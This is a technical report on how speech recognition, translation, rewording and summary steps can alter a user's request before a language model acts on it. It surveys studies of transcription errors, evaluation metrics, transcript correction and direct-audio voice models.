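# Preserving user intent when speech recognition, translation or rewriting comes before the model

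## How a request can change before it reaches the model

Many people reach an AI model through another program that changes their words first. A dictation app turns speech into text, a translation tool puts a question into English, a search assistant rewords it, or a summary replaces a long conversation. The model then acts on the converted text, so if that text no longer matches what the person meant, the model can follow it exactly and still do the wrong thing.

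In this report, the principal is the person or organisation whose instructions the model should carry out, usually the user. A conversion step is any program that changes the principal's words before they reach the model, and the received text is what the model gets as a result. Intent is what the principal wants done, including any limits they set, as distinct from the received text.

### From intent to action

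Suppose a woman is clearing out her mailbox by voice and says, "Don't delete the drafts from May." The automatic speech recognition (ASR) program, or recogniser, misses the first word and writes "Delete the drafts from May." An assistant built on a language model gets that sentence as its received text. The command is clear and ordinary, so the assistant deletes the drafts. Engineers call a system in which a recogniser writes a transcript and a text model answers it a cascade.

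What a speaker says can differ from what they meant to say, even before speech recognition starts. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) had one member of their team read 106 prepared messages aloud, then compared the script with a corrected transcript of the speech and found differences in 85 messages. Out of 10,776 words, the reader added 242, left out 88 and changed 123. Most of these differences were small slips, repeats and self-corrections. People who make up a request as they speak probably deviate more from what they meant to say.

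The four kinds of conversion step are speech recognition, translation, rewriting and summarising. Translating a request into another language, usually English, before the model receives it is called pre-translation. Rewriting programs reword a request, for instance to make a better search query or a fuller description for an image generator. Summarising matters most for AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks with software tools. When a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the history with a summary so that the agent can continue. Developers call this compaction.

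These kinds overlap in practice. Some dictation services offer a clean-up setting that removes fillers, repeats and self-corrections, so one program both transcribes and rewrites. Mansoor and colleagues found that Google's version cut the error rate on quiet English from 6.9% to 3.9% when they scored the text against the script, which was the message the reader meant to send. The setting showed no gain when they scored the text against the words the reader spoke. So a converter can bring the text closer to the intent than the speech was by changing what the speaker said.

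The idea of a message passing through a noisy channel goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which diagrams the path from a source through a transmitter, channel and receiver to a destination. Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A user's request, however, must keep its meaning, which can be lost even when nearly every word gets through.

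### Kinds of error

The simplest error is substitution, where one word replaces another. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added noise to recordings of simulated medical consultations and compared the transcripts with those from the clean audio. One patient's pain had been intense "for the last two hours", but the transcript of the noisy audio gave the duration as two days. Another patient could climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless, which the transcript changed to three or four steps.

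Omissions range from single words to long stretches of speech. In the same set, a patient said "I don't see that larger circular rash", but the transcript left out "don't", which reversed the meaning. Mansoor and colleagues joined English clips to clips in other languages and tested eleven systems with only English selected in the settings. Three systems omitted the non-English part in 86–99% of recordings.

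A request can also gain details before it reaches the model. One transcript from Jiang and colleagues starts with an aching ankle, then adds blood in the stool and "I take Metformin" (a diabetes drug). Neither addition is in the clean version.

An error can also occur when every word is correct but one is taken in the wrong sense. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, borrow an example from the Marx Brothers. Groucho says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones" to introduce him, and Chico asks where he should meet him. Translation programs constantly have to choose between senses, because the target language often has no word with the same range of meanings. Spanish "banco" can mean a bank or a bench, and an English translation has to choose one.

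Last, a conversion step can remove tone or context. Clark and Brennan describe a speaker who identifies a picture as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", using a questioning intonation to ask the listener whether the description is good enough. Without the intonation or the question mark, the words become a statement. If an earlier message introduced a colleague called May, "the drafts from May" could mean her drafts, but in a summary that leaves her out, the phrase will seem to refer to the month.

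### Counting errors, and what the count misses

The usual measure of a recogniser is word error rate, or WER. A program lines up the transcript with the correct text and counts the substituted words (S), the missing or deleted words (D) and the added or inserted words (I). It then divides by the number of words in the correct text (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. It suits Mandarin, which puts no spaces between words, and Korean, where word boundaries are often unclear.

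Word error rate (WER) can be the same for a minor error and one that reverses the request. If the recogniser drops "don't" from "Don't delete the drafts from May", it gets one of six words wrong, a WER of about 17%. Dropping "please" from "Please delete the drafts from May" gives the same WER but only makes the request slightly less polite. Character error rate (CER), counting letters only, is lower for the more harmful error, because "don't" is 4 of 26 letters (15%) and "please" is 6 of 28 (21%).

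Real recognisers can also get a lower word error rate (WER) for a transcript that reverses the speaker's meaning. *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two systems' transcripts of a sentence from a recorded talk that ends "you have not changed the story". One system dropped "not" and had a WER of 8.33%. The other kept "not" but added "uh, well" at the start, and had a WER of 16.67%.

In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) measured how changes to a request affect what a model does. They took 210 requests to a tool-using assistant and made single edits of the same size to different kinds of words. In "Set the temperature to 22", for example, they could change "the" to "a" or "22" to "32". They then counted how many fewer requests led to the right action.

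| Sort of word changed | Fall in correct actions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Negation | 25.7 |
| Number | 21.9 |
| Name of a person, place or product | 17.1 |
| Word that selects the action | 12.4 |
| Other detail of the action | 9.5 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 |
| Other word with no role in the task | 1.4 |

These figures come from a small model, with about 7 billion parameters, and a second model of similar size gave nearly the same ranking. A stronger model would surely recover some of the loss, but it is hard to see how it would correct "32", since nothing about a request for 32 degrees looks wrong unless the model knows something about the room. Most of the negation edits did not change the outcome, though 58 of the 210 requests went from right to wrong.

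The most worrying results come from medicine. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, on 272 consultations, mild background noise raised WER by only 0.71 percentage points, but the share of unsafe clinical notes roughly doubled from 13.6%. Another language model graded the notes against facts that physicians had checked. In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians instead rated how far the errors in 298 patient utterances would have changed their understanding of the patient, and WER corresponded poorly to their ratings.

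A lower word error rate (WER) does not reliably mean fewer changed answers. Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models*, had a language model answer the same questions twice, once from the correct text and once from the transcript. One recogniser had a WER of 4.41% on a set of audiobook recordings, and 25.40% of the answers differed. On another set of read speech, its WER was higher, at 5.64%, but only 14.77% of the answers differed. Some of the changed answers may be due to ordinary variation between two runs of a model.

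*Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026), however, reports that 53–68% of the recognition error left over in its tests did not change the meaning, as judged by an automatic measure of how close two sentences are in meaning. Ellis and colleagues point out that such measures can miss a lost "not", so the true share may be somewhat lower. Most recognition errors are probably still harmless, but WER does not show which ones are harmful.

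### A ceiling on recovery

Processing a signal cannot add information about its source. This theorem of information theory, called the data processing inequality, limits how well even a very capable model can work out what the user meant. The model's answer can therefore carry no more information about the user's intent than the received text and the context together.

In symbols, let W be what the user wants, T the received text, C the context available to the model (earlier messages, the user's files) and A the answer. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If the model has no other route to the user's wishes than T and C, then

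I(W; A) ≤ I(W; T, C)

The mailbox case shows why. Suppose two people have identical mailboxes and histories. One says "Don't delete the drafts from May" and the other says "Delete the drafts from May", but the recogniser writes the second sentence for both. The model receives the same input in both cases, so whatever rule it follows, it will treat the two people alike and the result will be wrong for one of them. A better model can get closer to the ceiling but can't raise it, because the recogniser has already removed the difference between the two requests.

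The same limit applies one stage earlier. A speech recogniser cannot add information about the user's intent that was absent from the speech, unless it has another source, such as the user's contact list. Removing "um" adds no information, but it can make the existing information easier to use. Raising the limit requires new evidence, either from the user or from the audio, which carries tone and hesitation that a transcript leaves out.

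### Working back to the likely meaning

Below the ceiling there is often a good deal of room, because context can make one reading far more likely than another. Bayes' rule describes how to combine the two sources:

P(intent | text, context) ∝ P(text | intent) × P(intent | context)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the chance that this intent would have produced this text, conversion errors included. The second is how likely the intent was before the text arrived. (This form assumes that the context has no effect on how often the recogniser errs.)

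Suppose the received text is "Delete the drafts from May". Earlier messages make it 70% likely that the user wants to keep those drafts and 30% likely that she wants them gone. The recogniser drops "don't" 2% of the time, and it transcribes "delete" requests correctly 95% of the time. Then:

- keep: 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014
- delete: 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285

The chance that she meant "keep" is 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.285), or about 4.7%. The text outweighs the context, as it should when the recogniser is good. But 4.7% is still more than double the 2.1% it would be if the context favoured neither reading. If the context made "keep" 95% likely, for example because she had just written that an auditor needed those drafts, the chance would be 29%. At 99% it would be 68%, and the better guess would be that the recogniser had dropped a word. Whether a 4.7% risk is low enough to go ahead depends on how much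 harm a wrong deletion would do.

In practice, the 2% is the weak point in the sum above, because a model that receives only text seldom has information about how reliable the recogniser was on that occasion, and reliability varies enormously. Mansoor and colleagues found two commercial systems with almost the same WER on quiet English, 7.4% and 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, one left out 28% of the words and the other 1%. Much of the loss came in long stretches, so the 28% can't simply replace the 2% in the sum, but it shows that a figure measured in good conditions can be very misleading.

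Correcting transcripts from context alone produces roughly the results the formula predicts. Pulikodan and colleagues asked a language model to correct transcripts without the audio. Word error rate fell from 20.46% to 11.56% for a weak recogniser, but rose from 2.76% to 4.33% for a strong one tested on different recordings. When errors are rare, an odd phrase is usually what the person said, so replacing it is more likely to add an error than fix one.

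Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, counted the errors a model introduced separately from those it fixed. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, its own draft transcripts to correct. It introduced errors into 13–32% of the drafts that were already right when it worked without the audio, compared with 1–3% when it had the audio. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the audio may not account for the whole gap. In one medical dictation, the model changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". In another, it used general knowledge to correct "forxa" to the drug name "forxiga". When a different recogniser's draft contained "oxyconosol", the model changed it to "oxycontin", an opioid, but the speaker had said "oxiconazole", which treats fungal infections.

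### Silent errors

A silent error is a conversion error that leaves fluent, plausible text, so the model gets no sign that anything is wrong. "Oxycontin" and "Delete the drafts from May" are both silent errors, whereas "Oxyconosol" looks wrong enough that a careful reader would stop at it, and a model might too. In another silent error, from the same medical recordings, the speaker said "seizure" and the recogniser wrote "see you soon". The text-only corrector left that phrase unchanged.

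Missing words are especially hard to notice. Two of the systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested cut off the last three or more words of 4 of the 16 whispered messages. Such a cut leaves no visible gap, and if the lost words were "but not until Friday", the rest would still read as a complete instruction.

Many recent recognisers produce fluent text because they contain a language model, which favours likely sequences of words. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that when the part that processes the sound supplies too little information, the language model can rely on patterns in text and fill in plausible words that the audio does not fully support. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* that recognisers sometimes write fluent text that has nothing to do with the speech. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for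 Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists cases in which the recogniser translated the speech or carried out the spoken instruction instead of transcribing it, as well as cases of baseless repetition and large deletions.

The recogniser often assigns probabilities to several candidate words at each point. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) uses signals of this kind to locate likely errors. A plain transcript leaves out these probabilities. A word chosen with a probability of 51% over an alternative at 49% looks the same as one chosen at 99% over 1%, so the transcript doesn't show the model which words were uncertain.

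Checking whether the output stays stable won't reliably expose the problem either. Jiang and colleagues found that mild noise roughly doubled the unsafe notes, yet in more than 90% of consultations the system gave the same urgency rating as it had for the clean recording.

People in conversation check when they aren't sure what they heard. In an exchange that Clark and Brennan analyse, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She isn't sure she caught the end of the question, so she says "have a car?" and answers only after he says "yeah". She can check because she notices that something was unclear, but a silent error gives the listener no sign that anything is wrong.

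## Spoken questions passed to a text model: a test in Korean

In a cascade, the language model works from the speech recogniser's transcript, including any errors. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) measures how much these errors harm the model's answers, using 1,500 questions from KorQuAD, a Korean reading test that pairs each question with a passage containing the answer. Jung and Choi had a synthetic Google voice read the questions aloud, mixed in recorded noise at seven levels, transcribed the results with OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, and gave the transcripts to four language models. Each model also got the correct passage as text, so only the question could contain errors.

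The noise levels are in decibels (dB). At +20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one. As a baseline, each model also answered the original written questions. SOLAR-10.7B had the lowest baseline, at 0.663, and EXAONE-3.5-32B the highest, at 0.870 (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters). Dividing each later score by the model's own baseline gives the share it kept:

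| Speech relative to noise | Character error rate | SOLAR-10.7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | EXAONE-3.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 3.2% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| +20 dB | 3.5% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| +5 dB | 6.9% | 96% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 0 dB | 11.4% | 94% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| −5 dB | 25.8% | 84% | 81% | 84% | 83% |
| −10 dB | 49.8% | 71% | 63% | 68% | 67% |

On average, the models kept about 99% of the baseline at +20 dB, 96–97% at +5 dB and 67% at −10 dB. The weakest model lost about the same share as the strongest. Jung and Choi conclude that the main bottleneck is information lost in recognition rather than the language model's ability.

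A calculation shows why equal shares fit that conclusion. Suppose noise makes a share d of the questions unrecoverable, and those questions are no easier or harder than the rest. A model that scores a on correct text will then score about a × (1 − d) on the transcripts, so every model keeps the same share of its score, 1 − d. At −10 dB, d would be about a third.

But the shares would also be equal if the four models were about equally good at repairing questions. Ability does seem to matter somewhat, since at −10 dB the larger of the two Qwen models kept 68% and the smaller kept 63%.

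### One wrong syllable

Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, and each block counts as a character. Many Korean words come from Chinese, and their parts are often single syllables, so one wrong block can replace a whole unit of meaning. In one transcript, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became one about the calendar of the "first dynasty". The Korean words for Qing (*cheong*) and "first" (*cheot*) differ only in their last consonant. This is a silent error because the resulting question is still grammatical.

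Typing errors in Korean can do the same thing. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, point out that dropping the final consonant of a block always leaves another valid block. For example, this turns *gamgi* ("a cold") into *gagi* ("going"), and a spelling checker that looks for malformed blocks would miss the error.

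Jung and Choi collected 1,206 cases in which the transcript differed from the correct question by exactly one character. The wrong character was in a content word in 1,056 cases and in a particle, a short ending that marks a word's role in the sentence, in the other 150. Qwen2.5-7B scored an F1 of 0.647 on all 1,206 cases, with 0.643 for errors in content words and 0.677 for errors in particles. Its baseline on all 1,500 questions was 0.819, so one wrong character seems to lower F1 by 0.172.

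That comparison isn't matched, because Jung and Choi do not give the model's score on the correct text of the same questions. Questions that are hard to transcribe may also be hard to answer, and the paper's other results suggest that this accounts for part of the gap. With no added noise, the model's F1 fell by only 0.006 over the full set of 1,500 questions. If a one-character error really lowered a question's F1 by 0.172, such errors in about 50 questions would cause that whole fall, even if no other error did any harm. But 3.2% of the characters were wrong in that condition, so errors probably appeared in far more than 50 questions.

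The matched edits by Wang and colleagues, which changed one word at a time in the same request, are better evidence that small errors do damage. When recognisers made the errors themselves, the assistant took the wrong action in 20 of 42 cases with an error in a negation, compared with 19 of 201 with an error in a function word. Some of those transcripts contained other errors too, but the difference is large and agrees with the matched edits.

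### Telling the model to expect errors

Jung and Choi also tried a simple remedy, adding a note to the prompt that the question came from speech recognition and might contain errors, and asking the model to infer the original intent. Averaged over the seven noise levels, the note changed the scores of the two 32B models by at most about 0.006. Qwen2.5-7B's F1 fell by 0.008, and SOLAR-10.7B's fell by 0.037, from 0.606 to 0.569.

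The most likely reason is that the note doesn't indicate which word is wrong. A model given "first dynasty" has to identify "first" as the error and recover "Qing", which sounds similar in Korean, and the note helps with neither. The note may also lead a model to treat correct words as errors, which could explain SOLAR's loss, although Jung and Choi don't analyse that model's wrong answers. They tested only one wording, so a better one might help more.

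Warnings did little to help with typing errors either. Lee and Lee added typing errors to 35,030 Korean exam questions and told four small models that the question might contain them. The warning's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.1 percentage points to a gain of 1.3, and the largest gain was on questions without errors. On a set of maths problems, a similar warning cut one model's accuracy on clean questions from 34% to 18%. Asking the models to reason step by step worked much better, but it helped with clean questions too, so only part of the gain can come from handling errors.

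Lee and Lee also found that typing errors can be detected from the models' internal activations, even when a warning doesn't help. They trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to separate clean questions from ones with errors. Given one of each, it picked out the one with errors about 90–94% of the time, or 84–92% for dropped final consonants. The classifier detects that a question contains an error, but not where. Lee and Lee used it to switch on step-by-step reasoning only for questions it flagged, which kept much of the benefit for most kinds of error and cut output length by about 37%.

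Warnings seem more useful when they point to the suspicious passage. Gu and colleagues had a language model correct transcripts of Mandarin lessons and English talks, using the ten utterances on either side as context. The model either corrected the text directly or first worked through a set of questions to identify likely errors and suggest repairs. Compared with direct correction, identifying likely errors first cut the rate of meaning-changing errors from 6.96% to 5.31% on the lessons and from 5.11% to 3.93% on the talks. Some of that improvement may come from the extra reasoning the guided version did on each passage.

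The recogniser itself is in a better position to mark the weak spots, because it has the audio. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, trained a small version of Whisper to write a placeholder where it was unsure, instead of a fluent guess. They needed to decide how bad a placeholder is compared with a wrong word, so they asked 42 people which of two transcripts they found more reliable. From 980 such choices they estimated that a placeholder is about half as bad. Their score for a transcript is

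RAS = (correct words − weighted errors) / words in the correct text

where an ordinary error has a weight of 1 and each word that a placeholder covers has a weight of about 0.5. On clean English audiobooks, training raised the score from 0.860 to 0.881, and in heavy noise it raised it by 0.266. Simply replacing every word below a confidence threshold gave a much smaller gain on the clean recordings, to 0.865.

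Huang and colleagues did not test whether a language model answers better from such transcripts. It seems likely to in the Qing case, because the question "What was the calendar of the [unclear] dynasty?" is easy to answer when it comes with a passage about the Qing calendar.

### Repairing the transcript first

A language model can also correct the transcript before anything acts on it. The best recent result is for West Frisian, which has about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the recogniser's five best guesses at each sentence and asked for a corrected version. Word error rate (WER) fell from 13.5% to 8.9% on a public set of recordings. It fell from 21.1% to 13.8% on sentences that had never been online, which GPT-5.1 is unlikely to have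 seen in training.

Both results are better than choosing the best of the five guesses every time, which would have left 9.6% and 18.0%. In one sentence, the speaker said that only about twenty people were at an information evening. None of the five guesses contained *mar*, the word for "only", but GPT-5.1 restored it from similar-sounding words such as *mat* and *moat*.

GPT-5.1 still fixed only 45% of the errors in the public set and 43% in the other. It also added roughly one new error for every four or five it fixed. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, hardly improved the transcripts, even after training on Frisian examples. So the strength of the corrector matters a great deal here, although GPT-5.1 also had five guesses to work from, which contain more information about the speech than the single transcript the Korean models had.

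The gains are less reliable when the model has only a single transcript and no audio. Kudryavtsev and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct Whisper's transcripts of English medical dictation, which had a WER of 16.06%. With the text alone, Gemini made almost no difference to the overall rate. With the audio, it lowered the rate by 1.52 percentage points, though its instructions in that test also allowed more kinds of correction.

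Knowing the subject of a spoken question helps in correcting its transcript. In *Lost in Transcription* (2026), speech recognisers dropped underscores from programming questions and replaced code terms with everyday words that sound similar. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, handled the errors poorly, but a correction step designed for code improved both the transcripts and the answers.

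A corrector without that kind of knowledge can make a question fluent but change its meaning. Lee and Lee ran typed questions through a Korean grammar corrector, which turned a badly garbled question about accounting information into a readable one about information in general.

Longer reasoning doesn't solve this either. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on 164 maths problems, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Wrong letters lowered its score by 7.3 percentage points without reasoning and had no measurable effect with it. When another model had first compressed the problems, the score fell by 27.0 points without reasoning and 33.5 with it. A misspelt word usually keeps enough letters to be recognisable, but compressing a problem may remove a detail that the answer depends on.

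### Is lost information the bottleneck?

The Frisian result shows that a strong model can recover much more from a faulty transcript than a weak one. Jung and Choi's four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their equal losses may partly reflect a limit of that generation. Finding the best achievable score would require testing a much stronger reader, such as a Korean speaker, on the same transcripts and passages.

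Results for newer models are mixed. In *FormBharo*, Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026) built a phone assistant that enrols Hindi-speaking mothers in a health programme by asking for the details on a form. They tested eleven language models on answers recorded by five women, some in quiet conditions and some with background noise, a distant microphone or unusually fast or slow speech. The four models that did best on correct text, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, lost at most 4.63 percentage points per answer when they worked from transcripts. GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with one recogniser but only 3–4 with two others. Missing information alone can't explain such uneven losses. The way each recogniser writes things down may also matter, because GPT-5.4-mini did better on the first recogniser's transcripts than on the correct text.

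The completed forms, however, support Jung and Choi. The eleven models filled in between 92.8% and 100% of the fields correctly when given correct text, but between 83.4% and 87.1% when given transcripts from a recogniser called Nova-3. GPT-5.5 fell from 99.95% to 84.7%, slightly below the older GPT-4.1's 86.3%. If the recogniser gets a caller's name or phone number wrong, nothing else in the conversation is likely to contain the right one, so even a better model is unlikely to recover it.

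In the Korean test, the passage could help a model repair the question, whereas a spoken command such as "Delete the drafts from May" usually comes with much less context. For example, a passage about the Qing calendar makes it fairly clear which dynasty the person meant. The passage may also let a model guess the answer without understanding the question, which would help explain how the models kept two thirds of their scores when half of the characters were wrong. Jung and Choi did not test the models on the passages alone, so the size of this effect is unknown.

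Other choices in the experiment probably make the losses look smaller than they would be in practice. Jung and Choi used a single synthetic voice. Hu and colleagues note that such a voice articulates perfectly, so a recogniser makes fewer errors on it than on a person. Adding noise to it doesn't reproduce hesitation, an unfamiliar accent or a speaker who changes their mind. Jung and Choi also removed every question containing digits, to avoid confusion over how to read the digits aloud, but numbers were among the most damaging words to get wrong in the test by Wang and colleagues.

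The claim about lost information is best supported for names, numbers and other details that the context does not repeat. It is too strong as a general claim about transcripts, because GPT-5.1 could correct many errors that a smaller model did not. Still, in Jung and Choi's side test, a model that processed the audio directly beat a comparable cascade, which suggests that the transcripts had lost information present in the audio.

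### Judging a recogniser by the answers

If the harm from recognition errors depends on which words are wrong and what the model can repair, it makes sense to judge a recogniser by how its errors affect the model's answers. Pulikodan and colleagues do this with the Answer Error Rate (AER), the share of answers that change when the model gets the transcript instead of the correct text. One language model writes the questions, a second answers them from both versions, and a third judges whether the two answers to each question mean the same thing.

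AER needs no human-written answers, so it is easy to apply to new recordings. But it seems to measure a lot besides recognition errors. On recordings of political speeches, the WER of seven recognisers ranged from 17.8% to 44.1%, while AER stayed between 43.5% and 47.4%. If recognition errors caused most of the changed answers, the recognisers with lower WER should have had much lower AER. Pulikodan and colleagues do not report how often the answers differ between two runs on the correct text.

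AER also counts a changed answer as an error even if the new answer is better. With the spoken Telugu questions in *VākQA* (2026), a recogniser's transcripts led to worse answers than the correct text for 11.9% of questions and better ones for 4.8%. In one failure, the recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with a similar-sounding one, and the model's answer changed from "fungus" to "heat". In an average score such as Jung and Choi's F1, the gains cancel some of the losses, so the score can hide how many people got a worse answer.

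When a task has a definite right outcome, a test can score that directly. In a test by Wang and colleagues, the assistant took the right action for 82.3% of requests when given the correct text, 74.9% when given Whisper's transcripts and 71.9% when given transcripts from the weakest of three recognisers. Ranking the recognisers by word error rate gave the same order, so word error rate isn't always misleading.

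WER was misleading for the Hindi forms. Nova-3 had the lowest WER of the five recognisers that Dalmia and colleagues compared, at 83%, but much of that came from harmless differences in how words were written. After a language model discarded mismatches that meant the same or sounded similar, Nova-3's rate fell to 10.4%, the second highest of the five, while Scribe v2's was 6.2%. The median language model filled in 91.8% of the fields correctly with Scribe v2 and 85.5% with Nova-3, and Dalmia and colleagues chose Scribe v2 for their assistant.

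## Voice models that take in the audio directly

A direct-audio model is a language model that takes in sound instead of a transcript. This can make it possible to recover more of the user's intent, but it is less clear how much of the extra information in the audio current models use.

### What the sound adds

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, calls this extra information the acoustic surplus. If A is the audio, T its transcript and Y the correct answer to the task, then

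acoustic surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

The first term measures how much the audio reveals about the correct answer, and the second measures how much the transcript reveals. For the topic of a news story, the surplus is close to zero as long as the recogniser gets most of the words right. For sarcasm it can be large, since "great idea" may be praise or a complaint depending on the tone. A recognition error also creates a surplus. If the recogniser drops "don't" from "Don't delete the drafts from May", the word is still in the audio.

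Billa hypothesizes that when the surplus is near zero, a direct-audio model and a cascade will give the same answer to each question, even when it is wrong. This doesn't follow from the formula alone, because two systems can have the same information and use it differently. The hypothesis also requires the direct-audio model to work out the words and reason from them much as a text model would.

To test this, Billa had to separate the effect of the audio from the effect of the language model. A direct-audio model built on an older language model may disagree with a cascade because the cascade's language model is better. Billa therefore built cascades by pairing the recogniser Whisper-large-v3 with the language model inside each of three open direct-audio models: Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox, Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-Multimodal. A fourth model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash,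 is closed, so Billa could compare it only with cascades built on a different language model.

### How closely the answers agree

Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means two systems agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. When sorting news stories into four topics, Ultravox and its matched cascade had a kappa of 0.93, which means they gave the same answer for about 95% of stories if both used the four topics equally often. Two cascades that differed only in the size of their recogniser had kappas of 0.93–0.98, so on this task Ultravox agreed with its cascade about as much as the two cascades agreed with each other.

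On commonsense questions, Ultravox agreed more closely with a cascade that used the same language model (kappa of 0.78) than with one that used a different language model (kappa of 0.65).

When Ultravox and its cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. However, in 81% of these shared errors, both systems had the words right. For example, both put a story about a Cisco and Microsoft partnership under business instead of science and technology. Most of the shared errors therefore come from the shared language model and are weak evidence of how the systems recognize speech. A question about a "mountie" supports the hypothesis better. Both systems took this as "Amante", lost the clue to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

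News topics are also an easy test, because a word like "football" is often enough to identify the topic. Judging whether a short text is positive or negative is closer to following an instruction, since one "not" can reverse the answer. Kappa on that task was 0.75, which means Ultravox and the cascade gave different answers for about one text in eight if the two labels are equally common. So Ultravox is nearly equivalent to a cascade when the gist is enough, but less so when single words matter.

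Qwen2-Audio diverged much more from its matched cascade, with kappa between 0.54 and 0.85 on these three tasks, and matching the language model hardly raised their agreement. The divergence didn't improve its results. On sarcasm, where tone should help most, its kappa was 0.05 and it chose correctly between two answers 52.8% of the time. Gemini did better than the strongest cascade on sarcasm, 68.1% against 60.0%, though its language model may account for some of the gap.

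### Text inside the model

Billa also looked for text inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers and converts the result of the last one into words. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers to show which words they would produce. Almost none of the words from the first half of Ultravox's layers appeared in the correct transcript, but by the last layer 34% did. For a recording containing the phrase "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens produced "the House of Commons in July". The lens gives only a rough view, so the correct date may still have been in the model.

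Billa used an erasure test to check whether the model needs this text, removing the patterns in its internal activations that best predicted the spoken words and having it answer again. Accuracy on news topics fell from 82.9% to 0% for Ultravox and from 80.6% to 0% for Qwen2-Audio. Removing the same number of random patterns left Ultravox at 78.9%.

Billa concludes that the text is necessary for the answers. But guessing among four topics would score about 25%, so a score of 0% means the models had stopped giving usable answers. The erasure also continued while the models generated their answers, so it may have impaired that step as well as their processing of the audio. The test is good evidence that these models depend on something like text, but weaker evidence that they transcribe first and reason afterwards.

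Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, found similar signs in models trained on sentences that switch between sound and writing. These models had not been trained to transcribe, but for 72% of the words in natural speech, the spoken word was among the lens's ten most likely candidates at some layer of one model. The effect nearly disappeared in versions that did not start from a trained text model or were not trained on the mixed sentences. Direct-audio models probably work in text largely because their makers start with a text model and teach it to accept sound.

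Commercial models may have the same tendency. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two Qwen3.5 Omni models on calls in which the voice contradicted the words. In one, a caller authorised a bank transfer of $8,400 in a frightened voice, which may be a sign of coercion. The four models approved it in 19 of 20 runs. Yet when asked directly whether the speaker sounded frightened, three of the four could usually tell the frightened recording from a calm one.

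When told not to act on the words alone if the voice suggested coercion, the models escalated 15 of 20 transfer requests made in a frightened voice. A similar instruction barely helped when a crying caller told an emergency dispatcher that nothing was wrong, and the models still ended 19 of 20 of those calls as routine. The voices were synthetic and there were only five runs per model in each condition, but the pattern was very consistent. The models could describe what the voice conveyed beyond the words, but they seldom acted on it without being told to.

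### Why the noise tests disagree

Billa found that background noise hurt direct-audio models more than the cascade, even though noise makes transcripts worse, which should favor direct audio. On English speech with other voices talking as loudly as the speaker (0 dB), the cascade lost 0.5–4.2 percentage points, depending on the task. The direct-audio models lost 3.9–12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions. Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade on clean sentiment recordings to 5.6 points behind at 0 dB.

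In the Korean test, by contrast, a direct-audio model did better than a cascade at every noise level. Jung and Choi compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B. The two systems have nearly the same language model. The direct-audio model's F1 was higher by 0.037 on clean speech, 0.058 on average across the noisy conditions and 0.112 at −10 dB.

Part of that advantage must come from the language model inside Qwen2.5-Omni being better at this task, rather than from information lost in transcription. On clean speech the direct-audio model scored 0.850, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.819 on the correct written questions, so the cascade would have scored lower even with a perfect transcript. Subtracting the clean-speech gap leaves an average advantage in noise of about 0.021, and 0.075 at −10 dB. Direct audio still seems to help, but mainly when the noise is severe.

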